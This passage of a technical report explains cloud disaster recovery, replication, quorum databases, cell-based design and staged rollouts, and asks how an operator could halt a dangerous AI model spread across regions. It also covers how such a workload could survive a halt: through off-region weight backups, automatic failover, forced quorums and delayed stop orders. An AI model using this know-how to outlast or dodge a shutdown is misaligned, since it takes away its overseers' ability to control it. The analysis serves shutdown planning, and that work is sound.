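The amount of data lost depends largely on how the owner keeps the second copy up to date. In synchronous replication, a database confirms a write only after the second copy has stored it. A sudden failure then loses no confirmed writes, but every write has to wait for a message to travel to the second copy and back. Between zones this takes a few milliseconds. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a region 5,000 km away would add at least 50 milliseconds to each write.

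In asynchronous replication, the database confirms a write immediately and sends it to the other copy afterwards. Writes stay fast, but a sudden failure loses whatever the database had not yet sent. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* describes its continuous replication between regions as asynchronous. For Aurora, one of AWS's databases, the distant copy typically lags by less than a second. A bank could process thousands of payments in one second, which is a reason to have a person decide whether to switch regions or wait for the failed one to recover.

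Replication also leaves copies that an operator may overlook. If someone deletes a file from AWS's storage service S3, the copy in the second region survives by default. If the owner has turned on versioning, S3 also keeps the earlier version in the first region. Owners can also place backups in a separate AWS account, where someone who controls the main account may be unable to delete them. AWS recommends these measures against accidents, intruders and disloyal employees, but they would also protect an AI model's weights from an operator trying to delete them.

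### Four levels of readiness

AWS sorts recovery arrangements into four tiers. The times and relative costs in the table come from AWS's *Defining your DR strategy*. They are typical ranges for planning, not measurements of real recoveries.

| Tier | What the owner keeps in the second region | RPO | RTO | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup and restore | Copies of the data | Hours | Less than 24 hours | Low |
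| Pilot light (minimal standby) | A live database, with the other servers switched off | Tens of minutes | Tens of minutes | Medium |
| Warm standby (scaled-down standby) | The whole service, running at a smaller size | Minutes | Minutes | High |
| Active-active | A full-size copy that already serves users | Near zero | Zero or near zero | Highest |

With backup and restore, the copying is usually automatic, but someone has to decide to move the workload, create the machines and networks in the new region, install the programs and load the data. Owners who have defined their whole setup in code can recreate it with a few commands, while others have to rebuild it from memory and old documents. AWS's backup service does not restore anything by itself, but an owner can write a program that starts restores automatically.

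A pilot light keeps its data current automatically, but it cannot answer requests until a person or a script starts the servers. The standby database also has to become the primary, which takes a few minutes and a reboot for most of AWS's relational databases. Aurora can do it in less than a minute, and automatically if the owner chooses.

A warm standby can accept users immediately, so health checks can redirect traffic to it without human approval. It may be too small to serve all users until software or an engineer adds more machines.

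In an active-active arrangement, every region is already at work, but writes may still need to fail over. Many owners serve reads everywhere but send all writes to one region, to avoid conflicts between copies. If that region fails, users elsewhere can still read data but cannot change it until another region takes over the writes. AWS's statement that in active-active "there is no such thing as failover" is therefore slightly too strong. Other databases accept writes in every region and keep the latest version when two conflict.

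The tier also determines what a freeze in the second region would achieve. AWS's *REL13-BP02 Use defined recovery strategies to meet the recovery objectives* (2022) notes that the larger a warm standby is, the less its recovery relies on the control plane. A freeze would keep a backup or pilot light from becoming a working service, because both need new or restarted machines. It would hold a warm standby at its reduced size. It would not affect an active-active workload with enough spare capacity, so an operator would have to stop the running machines.

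### Where the time goes

Recovery time has six parts: detecting the failure, deciding to move, obtaining machines, preparing the data, starting the programs and redirecting users. Some can overlap, so their sum is an upper estimate.

The table compares a web shop that has a pilot light and needs 40 ordinary servers with an AI chatbot whose owner has stored the weights in a second region but has no chips running there. It uses AWS figures where they exist: up to 90 seconds for three failed health checks, less than a minute to promote an Aurora database, and a 60-second limit on saved DNS answers. The other figures are assumptions, and real values vary widely.

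| Step | Web shop | Large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Decision by a person | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Capacity | 3 minutes | Depends on free chips |
| Data | 1 minute | None, if the weights are already there |
| Start-up | 2 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Redirection | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 23.5 minutes | 34.5 minutes plus the wait for chips |

Deciding to fail over takes almost two thirds of the shop's recovery time. If the owner automates that decision and replaces the pilot light with a warm standby, the decision, capacity and start-up steps are no longer needed. The shop is then back in about 3.5 minutes, though it may run too slowly for a busy day.

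An AI model's weights are fairly easy to copy to a second region. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a single disk, or two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries one terabyte (8,000 gigabits) in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Since the weights of a finished model do not change, the owner can copy them once and leave them in the second region for years.

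Loading the weights into the chips takes longer when many servers do it at once. This example assumes that the chatbot needs 100 servers, each with eight accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. If each accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, a server has about 1.5 terabytes, which is enough for the weights and the conversations in progress. A server that reads 10 gigabytes per second loads the one terabyte of weights in 100 seconds. But 100 servers have to read 100 terabytes, and if the region's storage can supply only 100 gigabytes per second, the last server finishes after 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Engineers can shorten this by letting servers pass the file to one another. They can also load ten servers at a time, so that a tenth of the service is ready after 100 seconds.

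None of this helps without the 800 accelerators. AWS advises owners to check that their quotas, the limits on how much each customer may use, are high enough in the recovery region, but a high enough quota does not guarantee that machines are available. Accelerators are too expensive for most owners to leave idle, and after a regional failure many customers look for machines at the same time. In the Emirates in March 2026, even some ordinary machine types ran short in the surviving zones. An owner who has not reserved accelerators might wait days for them or fail to get them at all.

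Reserving spare accelerators is expensive, but less so for a workload that already runs in many regions. If the chatbot runs in two regions, its owner needs 800 accelerators in each, or 1,600 in total, to keep it running at full capacity after losing one region. With five regions, the owner needs only 200 in each, because the remaining four can carry the whole load. The total falls to 1,000, and the spare capacity falls from 800 to 200. Owners who already operate in many regions can therefore most easily afford automatic failover for AI models.

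A large AI company can also free up chips for the chatbot by pausing its own less urgent work, such as a training run or a batch of experiments. It can limit each customer's usage or substitute a smaller model.

A shortage of accelerators in the second region delays the return of full customer service much more than it delays the restart of the model. In this example, serving all the customers takes 800 accelerators, but running one copy of the model takes only eight. The shortage therefore offers little protection if the operator wants to keep a dangerous model from running at all.

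### The strikes of March 2026

The drone strikes on AWS in the Gulf tested every kind of recovery plan at once. By 3 March, two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates were badly impaired, and a strike close to a facility in Bahrain had cut power to one zone there. AWS told customers in both regions to recover from backups stored elsewhere and direct their traffic away.

Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces AWS's public updates on the failure of one zone in Bahrain. AWS reported errors at 05:56 UTC on 2 March, and about three hours later it had shifted traffic for most of its own services to other zones, but customers' virtual machines and disks in the damaged zone stayed down. AWS advised customers who needed them immediately to launch replacements from saved copies. Some had trouble doing so because the interfaces for managing machines and networks were also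 producing errors. AWS had restored the interfaces in the surviving zones by 14:23, almost eight and a half hours after its first report.

In the Emirates, the loss of a second zone also blocked access to stored data. EnterpriseAM, a business news publisher, reported that S3 was improving for new files but still could not reliably retrieve files saved before the strikes. Customers whose only backup was in the same region therefore could not rely on being able to retrieve it. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) concludes that the loss of two zones broke standard recovery plans, which assume that only one will fail.

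Several companies still recovered quickly. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem moved to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* reports that Careem was fully operational by Tuesday, 3 March, less than two and a half days after the first strike on Sunday. The food-delivery company Talabat, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the trading app Sarwa were also running again when EnterpriseAM published its account that week. EnterpriseAM's website had also gone down, and its staff moved it to another AWS region and replaced the missing data by hand from office computers.

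Others took longer. In a first-hand account in Bubbles' *When “Multi-Region Strategy” Means “Outrunning a Military Conflict”* (2026), a consultant needed about a week to move a platform with millions of users from Bahrain to Europe by hand, because every automated migration tool was also broken. This is one unverified account, but it fits a warning from the consulting firm BCG that recovery tools often depend on the systems that have failed. If engineers cannot sign in, create machines or change DNS records, a backup in another region is of little immediate use.

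Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and contact center were still down when Careem came back online. Christian explains that banks, hospitals and government agencies may be legally required to keep their data inside the country, which would prevent them from moving to a working region abroad. This could plausibly explain a slow recovery, but Christian does not name a customer that the law kept from moving. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* cautions that the damage at AWS may not have caused the banks' outages.

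Customers in Bahrain had more time to react. AWS advised them to leave after it lost the first zone in March, and most did so before a second zone failed in April and the whole region became unavailable, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Many of them therefore made planned moves while the region still partly worked. Those who stayed could recover only what they had stored elsewhere.

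The buildings have taken far longer to recover than most of the workloads. On 30 April AWS expected repairs in the Emirates to take several months. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* quotes AWS as saying that "some workloads continue to function normally" there, so damage to two of the three zones had not stopped every workload. When AWS gave up in September on the data left in Bahrain and in one Emirati zone, it was still replacing equipment in the Emirates and planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

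The strikes provided no clear test of AI failover. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that the US military uses AWS to run the AI model Claude for some intelligence work, but it is not known whether the strikes affected any military workloads.

### Automatic return between zones and between regions

The claim that workloads return before people can act is much stronger for zone outages than for region outages. Zones in a region are close enough for synchronous replication, so software can switch to a database copy in another zone without losing confirmed data. An AWS Auto Scaling group can spread its machines and their replacements over several zones, but only within one region. If that region goes down, the owner needs separate automation to create machines in another.

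The accounts from the Gulf fit this difference. Customers who ran their applications across several Emirati zones were unaffected by the loss of the first zone. When companies had to leave the region, those whose recoveries are described in any detail relied on their engineers, who took between a night and a week. But journalists tend to cover companies with visible outages. A service that was already running in Europe as well as the Gulf might have lost a region without its users noticing, and so gone unreported. The accounts of the strikes therefore show that many workloads lacked automatic failover between regions, but not what share had it.

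If the owner keeps only a backup in another region, an operator who switches off the first region may have hours in which to prevent a restart. If the owner keeps a pilot light there, the operator may have only tens of minutes. In either case, the operator can order the owner not to bring the workload back, or ask the provider to refuse to start machines for it. In March 2026 AWS instead urged its customers to move and helped them do it, so their recovery times are weak evidence of how fast a workload would return against the provider's wishes. An active-active workload gives the operator no such interval, because its other copies never stopped. The same is true of a large AI model that already serves users from several regions. If its owner keeps only the weights in a second region, the model needs accelerators there before it can run again, and an operator who controls access to them can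 keep the model from running in that region.

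## Quorum: when losing some sites stops the rest

A database that copies its data to a distant region asynchronously can lose confirmed writes in a failover, so many owners have a person decide whether to fail over. Other databases avoid this loss by confirming a write only after a quorum, meaning most of their replicas, has stored it. They can fail over automatically and safely, but when they can't reach a quorum they accept no writes, even in regions where every machine works. If a workload depends on such a database, switching off some of its regions can stop it in the others.

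### Why a majority has to agree

Suppose a bank stores an account balance of $100 in two regions, and the link between them breaks. If both regions keep accepting withdrawals, a customer can take out $100 from each, and the bank has two contradictory records when the link returns. Engineers call this split brain. Neither region can detect it, because a region that has burned down and a region behind a cut cable both fail to reply to messages.

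The usual remedy is to keep several replicas and let the database act only when a majority agrees. A majority of n replicas is n/2, rounded down, plus one. With five replicas, a majority is three, and two separate majorities would need six. Any two majorities therefore share at least one replica, because together they have more than n members. The shared replica already holds the first change, so it does not accept a second one that contradicts it.

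Under majority rule, a group of three replicas can lose one, a group of five can lose two and a group of seven can lose three. The *FAQ* for etcd, the database that holds Kubernetes' records, explains that adding one replica to an odd-sized group doesn't let it survive more losses. Four replicas need three to agree, so they can still lose only one. They can also split into two pairs, and then both pairs stop because neither has a majority.

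### Electing a leader and committing a change

The best-known procedure for reaching agreement while machines fail is Paxos, by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, present Raft, which produces an equivalent result and is easier to learn. etcd uses it. One server acts as leader and sends regular heartbeats to the others, and the procedure works as follows:

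1. Raft divides time into numbered terms, each of which begins with an election. A server that receives nothing from the leader for a randomly chosen interval, such as 150 to 300 milliseconds, raises the term number and asks the others for votes.
2. Each server votes for at most one candidate per term, and a candidate needs a majority to win. A term can therefore have no more than one leader.
3. The leader adds each change to its log, a numbered list of changes, and sends it to the other servers. Once a majority has stored the change, it counts as committed, and the leader carries it out and confirms it to the user.
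4. Servers reject messages from earlier terms. A leader that has been out of contact steps down when it meets a higher term number.

Committed changes survive a change of leader because any two majorities overlap. At least one server in any majority holds the committed change, and servers don't vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than their own. A later leader can overwrite an uncommitted change from an earlier term even if a majority has stored it, so a new leader decides what to commit by counting copies only of changes from its own term. Committing one of those also commits everything before it in the log.

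Elections and commitment both require a majority of the full cluster, with failed servers still counted in the total. The threshold doesn't fall as servers fail, which is why losing some sites can stop the rest. The servers in the majority must also be able to communicate, so an operator can break a quorum by switching machines off or by cutting the network between them.

### What the partition theorem proves

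A partition is a network failure that splits machines into groups that cannot exchange messages. In 2000, Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of partitions all at once. Gilbert and Lynch proved a precise version in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. They showed that no algorithm in an asynchronous network can implement a read/write data object that guarantees both availability and atomic consistency in all fair executions, including those in which the network loses messages.

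The terms have narrow meanings:

- In an asynchronous network, machines have no clocks, and a message can take any length of time.
- A read/write data object is a value that users can read and change.
- Atomic consistency means that operations appear to happen one at a time, each at a single instant. A read that starts after a write has finished must return that write's value or a later one.
- Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response, however long it takes.
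- A fair execution is, roughly, one in which every machine keeps getting turns to act.

In the proof, the machines are split into two groups and every message between them is lost. A user writes a new value to the first group, which has to complete the write because the system must be available. Another user then reads the value from the second group, which has to answer for the same reason. The second group never received the write, so it returns the old value, which violates atomic consistency.

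Gilbert and Lynch prove that the impossibility remains even when the machines have clocks that run at equal speed and the network either delivers a message within a known time or loses it. But clocks do allow a machine to wait for a reply and return possibly outdated data only if none arrives in time, which means a message was lost. Without clocks, a system that always answers cannot guarantee consistency even when the network loses nothing, because no machine can distinguish a lost message from a late one.

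The CAP theorem does not imply that a consistent database goes down entirely in a partition, although the popular summary that designers may "pick two" of the three properties can suggest this. etcd's *Failure modes* explains that when a cluster splits in two, the side with a majority carries on and the other side becomes unavailable. The cluster no longer meets Gilbert and Lynch's definition of availability, but most users might not notice.

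If a database accepts writes in every region, losing one region does not stop writes in the others, so losing quorum stops only workloads whose owners chose consistency over availability.

### Five replicas in three regions

Google Cloud's *Instance configurations* lists the layouts available for Spanner, one of Google's databases. One European layout has two replicas in Belgium, two in the Netherlands and one in Finland. A write needs three of the five replicas.

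| Regions lost | Replicas left | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 3 | Continue |
| Netherlands | 3 | Continue |
| Finland | 4 | Continue |
| Belgium and Netherlands | 1 | Stop |
| Belgium and Finland | 2 | Stop |
| Netherlands and Finland | 2 | Stop |

The database survives the loss of any one region, but losing any two stops all writes. An operator could therefore halt a workload that must write to the database by shutting down two regions and leaving the third running. This works even if one of the two is Finland, which has only one of the five votes.

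Cockroach Labs uses the same 2-2-1 split as Google in its competing database, CockroachDB, when an owner configures a three-region database to survive the loss of one region.

A database can span three continents but depend on two American regions for writes. In one Spanner layout, all five voting replicas are in Iowa, Oklahoma and South Carolina, while the replicas in Belgium and Taiwan only serve reads. Losing Iowa and Oklahoma would stop writes for all users, including those in Europe and Asia. Google Cloud generally places voting regions less than a thousand miles apart so that they can agree quickly.

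An operator could also stop the writes without switching off any machine, by cutting off all three European regions from one another. This would leave groups of two, two and one replicas, none with the three needed for a majority. etcd's FAQ states that an odd number of members guarantees a majority on one side of a partition, but this is true only if the network splits in two. Blocking only the traffic between the replicas would be less harmful than cutting the links, which would disrupt many other customers.

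Two regions are easier to stop than three, at least briefly. Spanner's layout for keeping data inside Germany has three replicas in Berlin and three in Frankfurt. A write needs at least two replicas in each region, so losing either region stops writes in both. The owner can then restore writes by switching to a quorum in the surviving region alone, which usually takes less than a minute. If the owner doesn't, Google makes the switch automatically, but this can take up to 45 minutes because Google first checks that the whole region has failed.

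An operator who shuts down Berlin therefore has to prevent both kinds of switch, or Frankfurt will resume. Google Cloud warns that choosing the wrong region for the quorum makes the database unavailable until that region returns. Someone with permission to change the quorum could presumably cause this outage deliberately by moving the quorum to Berlin just before Berlin is shut down.

### What continues without a majority

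When a database stops accepting writes, the programs that use it may keep running. A web shop's servers, for example, stay on and may still display its products, although they can't record orders. The shop has lost its function, but none of its programs counts as "stopped", and they can still do anything that doesn't require a write.

Many databases also keep serving reads. Any etcd member can answer a read that does not have to be current. Cockroach Labs' *Follower Reads* describes a similar option, in which a nearby replica answers with slightly old data even if a partition separates it from the replica in charge. The answers get older as the partition continues. Kimball (2018), in *follower reads when there's no quorum*, explains that without a quorum CockroachDB cannot advance the time up to which such reads are safe, because the missing majority may have accepted newer writes. An AI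 model that looks up facts in the database could keep working from a snapshot that no longer changes.

In the European Spanner layout, reads depend on which regions remain online. The replica in Finland is a witness. It votes on writes but doesn't store a full copy of the data and, according to Google Cloud, cannot serve reads. If Belgium and the Netherlands both go offline, reads stop too, unless the owner has added read-only replicas elsewhere.

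A finished AI model needs no quorum to answer queries, because its weights don't change and the replicas have nothing to agree on. If a partition separates two regions, the model can keep answering in both. The product around it may be less robust, because it has to check customers' accounts, record their usage and save their conversations. Users may lose the service when the account database is down, depending on whether its owner programmed it to reject requests in that case. An AI agent that saves its progress to a database after each step would probably stall at the next save if the database lost its quorum, unless it could save its progress somewhere else.

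According to the Kubernetes documentation, existing Pods might also keep running after the permanent loss of most etcd members, but no new ones can start. Nobody, including the operator, can change the cluster in this state, so an operator who wants to scale a workload to zero has to do it while etcd still has a majority.

The freeze could still help an operator who has physical control of the machines. Kubernetes normally replaces the Pods from a machine that stops responding, but it cannot do so without a majority in etcd. The operator can then switch off the machines one by one without the cluster starting replacements elsewhere.

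### Forcing a new majority by hand

A cluster lacks quorum only until enough of the missing sites return. etcd keeps its log on disk, so when the power comes back, its members replay the log, elect a leader and resume without human approval. If two regions in a 2-2-1 layout are offline, the cluster regains its majority when either one returns.

If the missing sites never return, the surviving sites cannot add new members, because that also requires a majority. Canonical's packaged version of etcd regularly checks for a lost majority and reports it in the application's status, according to *How to perform disaster recovery*. People can then bypass the majority rule by building a new cluster from a single snapshot of the data, as etcd's *Disaster recovery* explains. The restored members receive new identities and a new membership list, so they can form a majority among themselves. Another option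 is to start etcd with its existing data and overwrite the old membership, but the etcd project strongly discourages this because the process can crash if members of the old cluster are still running.

Forcing a new majority risks losing data. Suppose two replicas in region A and one in region B confirmed a payment, but the single replica in region C had not yet received it. If A and B become unreachable and an engineer rebuilds the database from C, the rebuilt database will not include the payment. If A and B are still running and have only lost contact with C, they hold four of the five votes and keep accepting writes, so the engineer has created the split brain that the majority rule was meant to prevent.

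A bank would hesitate to do this, but someone determined to restart a workload might accept the loss. Breaking the quorum therefore prevents automatic recovery more reliably than manual recovery. To keep the database from accepting writes again, an operator also has to control the surviving replicas and every snapshot, including backups stored outside the regions that went offline.

### Training runs that need every site

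Conventional synchronous training needs every GPU, not just a majority, so one failed GPU stops all the others. If a company spread such a run over two distant sites, losing one would stall the other within a training step. An operator who could reach only one site could therefore stop the whole run by switching that site off.

Losing a site stops the run only until the run's owner adapts. The machines at the surviving site still have power, and engineers can restart the run there from the last checkpoint if the site can read it and has enough memory for the model. If the sites had equal numbers of GPUs, the run would continue at roughly half speed. Meta's tests showed that a run divided into replicas can continue automatically after losing one, but those replicas were in neighboring buildings, so the tests are weak evidence of how a run spread over several regions would behave.

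Electricity regulators have begun to worry about the same coupling because sudden drops in demand can destabilize a grid. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) reports a warning from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid, that shared computing workloads could let a disturbance at one facility cut demand at others. Data centers in the eastern United States shed about 1,500 megawatts within seconds after a transmission line fault in July 2024. The paper does not attribute that drop to shared workloads, and data centers can also shed load by switching to batteries, so NERC's warning describes a plausible mechanism more than a documented event. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to file standards for such facilities by the end of the year.

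A distant site that stops drawing power from the grid may still be running on its batteries or generators. If its demand on the grid falls by 20%, either a fifth of its equipment has switched to backup power or all of it is doing less work. Albustami and colleagues show that, in a simplified model of steady operation, voltage and current at the grid connection are identical in the two cases. A fast recorder can sometimes distinguish them in the first moments after a disturbance. Otherwise, an operator needs data on the computing itself to check whether the site has stalled.

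The table shows how a partition between regions affects different workloads while the machines still have power.

| Workload | Does a partition stop it? | What can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to a database with a majority rule | Yes, on any side without a majority | People can force a new majority |
| Writes to a database that accepts them in every region | No | The owner has to resolve conflicts later |
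| Reads that may be out of date | No, if a full copy is within reach | The data stay frozen on a side without a majority |
| A finished AI model answering queries | No | The service may turn users away if it cannot check their accounts |
| Containers whose cluster has lost its etcd majority | No | The cluster cannot start new Pods or act on orders to remove old ones |
| A training run inside one site | No | It may stop if it cannot save checkpoints to remote storage |
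| A synchronous training run across several sites | Yes, at every site | Engineers can restart it at one site from a checkpoint |
| A training run whose replicas can drop out | Usually only in part | Replicas that lose the coordination service would presumably stall |

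## Cells and the deliberate isolation of faults

Under a majority rule, losing two of three regions can stop the third. Engineers instead divide many other large services into parts that share as little as possible, so that a fault in one leaves the rest working. If an operator stops 19 of 20 such parts, the last one still runs normally.

### Twenty cells behind one router

AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) describes dividing a service into cells, which it compares to the watertight compartments of a ship. Each cell is a complete copy of the service, with its own servers and database, and handles a share of the customers. A small program called the cell router forwards each request to the customer's cell, which it identifies from, for example, the customer number in the request. A control plane creates and removes cells and moves customers between them.

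Suppose a payments company divides its 100,000 customers equally among 20 cells, so that each cell serves 5,000. If a faulty update crashes one cell, 5% of customers lose the service and the other 95% are unaffected. Without cells, the same update could have affected everyone. Engineers call the share of a service that one fault can damage the fault's blast radius. Smaller cells reduce it, but the company then has more copies to run and more idle capacity to pay for.

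When a cell fails, often no other cell takes over its work. AWS writes that cells were "not designed as failover domains", because their main purpose is to contain overloads and bad updates. If a company puts each cell in a single zone and spreads the cells evenly over three zones, losing one zone cuts off a third of its customers until the zone recovers, unless the company pays to replicate each cell elsewhere. Cells that span several zones keep running when one zone fails, but engineers have less control when a zone is only partly broken.

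How cells affect a halt depends on whether the workload occupies one cell or many. A customer of the payments company usually has all its data and activity in one cell. A chatbot whose owner has divided it into 20 cells is harder to stop, because an operator who misses one cell leaves 5% of users with service and at least one copy of the model running. In AWS's *Guidance for a Cell-Based Architecture for Amazon EKS*, each cell is a separate Kubernetes cluster in a single zone, so scaling a chatbot built this way to zero could mean making the same change in 20 clusters. AWS also encourages owners to use separate accounts for their cells, so the operator might need permissions in 20 accounts.

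All the cells share the router, which makes it a single point of failure. Disabling it would cut users off from every cell but leave the cells running. Shutting down the control plane would not cut users off, because a well-designed router keeps its list of customers and cells in memory.

### Shuffle sharding

Engineers can shrink the blast radius further without adding machines. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* gives an example with eight servers. If engineers divide them into four fixed pairs, a customer whose requests crash both servers in a pair takes down a quarter of the service. In shuffle sharding, customers are still assigned two servers each, but the pairs may overlap. There are (8 × 7) / 2 = 28 ways to choose two servers from eight. If customers are spread evenly over these 28 pairs and one of them crashes both of its servers, the damage is as follows:

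- One pair, with 3.6% of customers, loses both servers.
- Twelve pairs lose one server, and their customers can carry on if their software retries failed requests.
- Fifteen pairs lose nothing.

AWS developed the method for Route 53, its DNS service, which attackers often try to flood with fake queries. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual name servers and assigns four to each domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. No two domains share more than two servers, so an attack that overwhelms all four of one domain's servers leaves every other domain with at least two.

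Shuffle sharding helps an operator stop a single workload if the operator knows where it runs, but otherwise makes the workload harder to stop. In the eight-server example, an operator with the assignment list can stop a customer by switching off two servers, and few other customers lose service completely. An operator without the list has to guess which servers to switch off. With fixed pairs, turning off two of the four pairs would stop half the customers. With shuffle sharding, turning off any four servers stops only six of the 28 possible pairs, or 21%. Even with seven servers off, seven pairs still have a working server.

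### Spare capacity and static stability

Cells and shuffle sharding limit how many customers a fault affects. AWS keeps spare capacity running so that it can still serve customers after losing a whole zone. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* calls a service statically stable if everything it was doing before a failure continues without new machines or other changes.

For example, a service that needs 60 servers at its busiest could run 30 in each of three zones. If one zone fails, the other two still have 60. The owner pays for 90 servers, 50% more than the load requires, and normally uses at most two thirds of each zone's capacity. With *n* zones the extra share is 1/(*n* − 1), so it falls as the number of zones grows, as with spare accelerators for an AI model. Launching replacements only after a failure is cheaper, but AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal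 behavior* warns that it is less effective when a whole zone fails.

Static stability also weakens some of the tools an operator might use to isolate a workload. On AWS, each physical host keeps a local copy of the information it needs to route its virtual machines' traffic. If the control plane fails, existing connections keep working, but AWS notes that the host might not receive a new firewall rule. An operator should therefore add any firewall rules before disabling the control plane.

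A network partition could cause the same problem by accident. AWS says that engineers design control planes to fail rather than give out incorrect information, but data planes generally keep working with outdated information.

AWS also separates some network equipment by zone. Suppose one of three zones is faulty and a request passes through two services in turn. If each service picks a zone at random, the chance of avoiding the faulty zone is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or 44%. If the second service always uses the same zone as the first, the chance stays at 2/3. For this reason, AWS built separate NAT gateways for each zone. Machines on a private network reach the internet through these gateways, so disabling one may block a workload's outgoing connections in one zone but not in the others.

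### Staged rollout

Spare servers offer little protection against a software update that breaks all of them. Providers release changes in stages so that a mistake shows up in one place before it can reach the rest. AWS (2021) described a typical schedule in comments to the US standards agency NIST. The release software, called a pipeline, first installs a change on one machine or container, which typically handles at most 10% of requests in its region or zone. It then updates the remaining machines in batches of up to a third. Between stages it waits for a period called bake time and checks for alarms.

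| Wave | Where the change goes | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One quiet region, one zone or cell at a time | 12 hours |
| 2 | One busy region, one zone or cell at a time | 2–4 hours |
| 3 | Three more regions | 2–4 hours |
| 4 | Up to 12 more regions | 2–4 hours |
| 5 | All remaining regions | 2–4 hours |

In each wave, the pipeline also waits at least an hour after the change reaches the first machine. The shortest waits add up to 23 hours before the change reaches most machines in the last wave: five single-machine waits of one hour, 12 hours after wave 1, and two hours after each of waves 2, 3 and 4. A release usually takes four or five business days, because the pipeline also waits between zones and cells, and teams avoid starting releases at night or on weekends. The schedule dates from 2020, when AWS had only 24 regions, so the current one may differ.

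AWS avoids changing several zones of a region at the same time, which *Implement change* describes as one of the company's most important rules for its own releases. For its virtual-machine service, two zones in the same region receive a release on different days. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises measuring bake times in hours and days rather than minutes, and Google Cloud tells customers to try a change on a few machines in one zone first.

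### A stop order in the release pipeline

If engineers sent a stop order through such a pipeline, it could take days to reach every region. The pipeline might also reverse the order, because AWS pipelines automatically undo a release when they detect an anomaly, such as requests suddenly dropping to zero. A successful stop order could cause that drop, so the pipeline might restore the previous version in the first cell and never send the order to the others. The release might also not start, because the pipeline blocks new releases while a serious alarm is active, as one probably would be in an emergency. Developers can override this block.

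Bans on new launches may also take effect in stages. Administrators of Microsoft's cloud can write a policy that denies requests to create certain resources. Microsoft's *Safe deployment of Azure Policy assignments* recommends enforcing such a policy in one region, testing it, and then extending it to other groups of regions, from quiet, non-critical ones to the busiest and most critical. An operator who imposed a freeze this way would leave the busiest regions open until last, and someone could start the workload there in the meantime.

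These delays apply to changes in software, settings and policies. An owner who only wants to switch off virtual machines can send the ordinary command to each region's control plane, with no bake time. Staged rollout is a serious obstacle mainly when a halt requires new code or new rules, for example if a provider has to make its launch system recognize and refuse a particular AI model. An owner who has a complete list of the workload's cells, and permission to act in all of them, can avoid most of the delay.

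### Stopping one customer, or everything at once

Cells also make a narrow shutdown easier. AWS advises owners to give the router an override table that assigns particular customers to particular cells, and lists quarantine as one use for it. An operator could move a suspect customer into an empty cell and shut down that cell without causing an outage for other customers. Some large customers already pay for their own cell, so the operator would not need to move them first.

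Moving a customer to a new cell takes time. The control plane copies the customer's data there, makes the new copy the official one, redirects requests and finally deletes the old data. If the operator shuts down the new cell before the last step, a copy of the data remains in the old one. With a dangerous workload, it may be better to shut down the original cell immediately and accept an outage for the other customers in it.

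If a halt requires a new release, engineers can shorten the waits between deployment stages. For urgent changes such as security fixes, AWS reduces these waits, called bake times, after a review by its most experienced engineers. The change still passes through the usual stages, but more quickly and with people watching. Microsoft recommends deciding beforehand who may approve a faster release and on what grounds.

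Removing the waits altogether would be riskier. Without them, a stop order that listed the wrong targets could shut down unrelated customers in every region before anyone noticed the mistake in the first one. AWS warns customers against manual emergency procedures that skip tests, and a shutdown procedure that engineers wrote during a crisis would be especially likely to need testing.

Owners can reduce this risk by building the stop mechanism in advance. AWS recommends feature flags, settings that let an owner turn part of a program on or off without installing a new version. An owner could add a stop flag to the program, release it through all the usual stages over a normal week and test it in one cell. In an emergency, the owner would only have to change the setting. But AWS also releases changes to its own feature flags in stages, with the same automatic rollback. An owner who copied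 this practice would have to exempt the stop flag from both the waits and the rollback. Anyone able to change the flag could then take down the whole service at once, so the owner would also have to protect the flag against mistakes and intruders.

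## Services shared by all regions as places to halt from

AWS releases new software region by region, over several days. Changes to names, permissions and settings can spread much faster, and many regions may depend on the same copy of this data. A chatbot running in five regions might use one identity system to check its credentials, one set of DNS records to find its database and one quota service to approve new machines. An operator who could disable one of these might be able to halt the chatbot in all five regions. The best evidence comes from accidents, because the large providers publish detailed accounts of what failed and what kept running.

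### An empty DNS record at AWS

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that many of AWS's own services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) traces the failure to the software that keeps DynamoDB's DNS records up to date. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists which load balancers should receive requests. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. Each copy runs in its own zone, so that the loss of one zone cannot stop the updates. That night, two Enactors interfered with each other:

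1. One Enactor was unusually slow in applying an old plan. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but that was no longer true by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address.
2. A second Enactor finished applying a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one at the main address.
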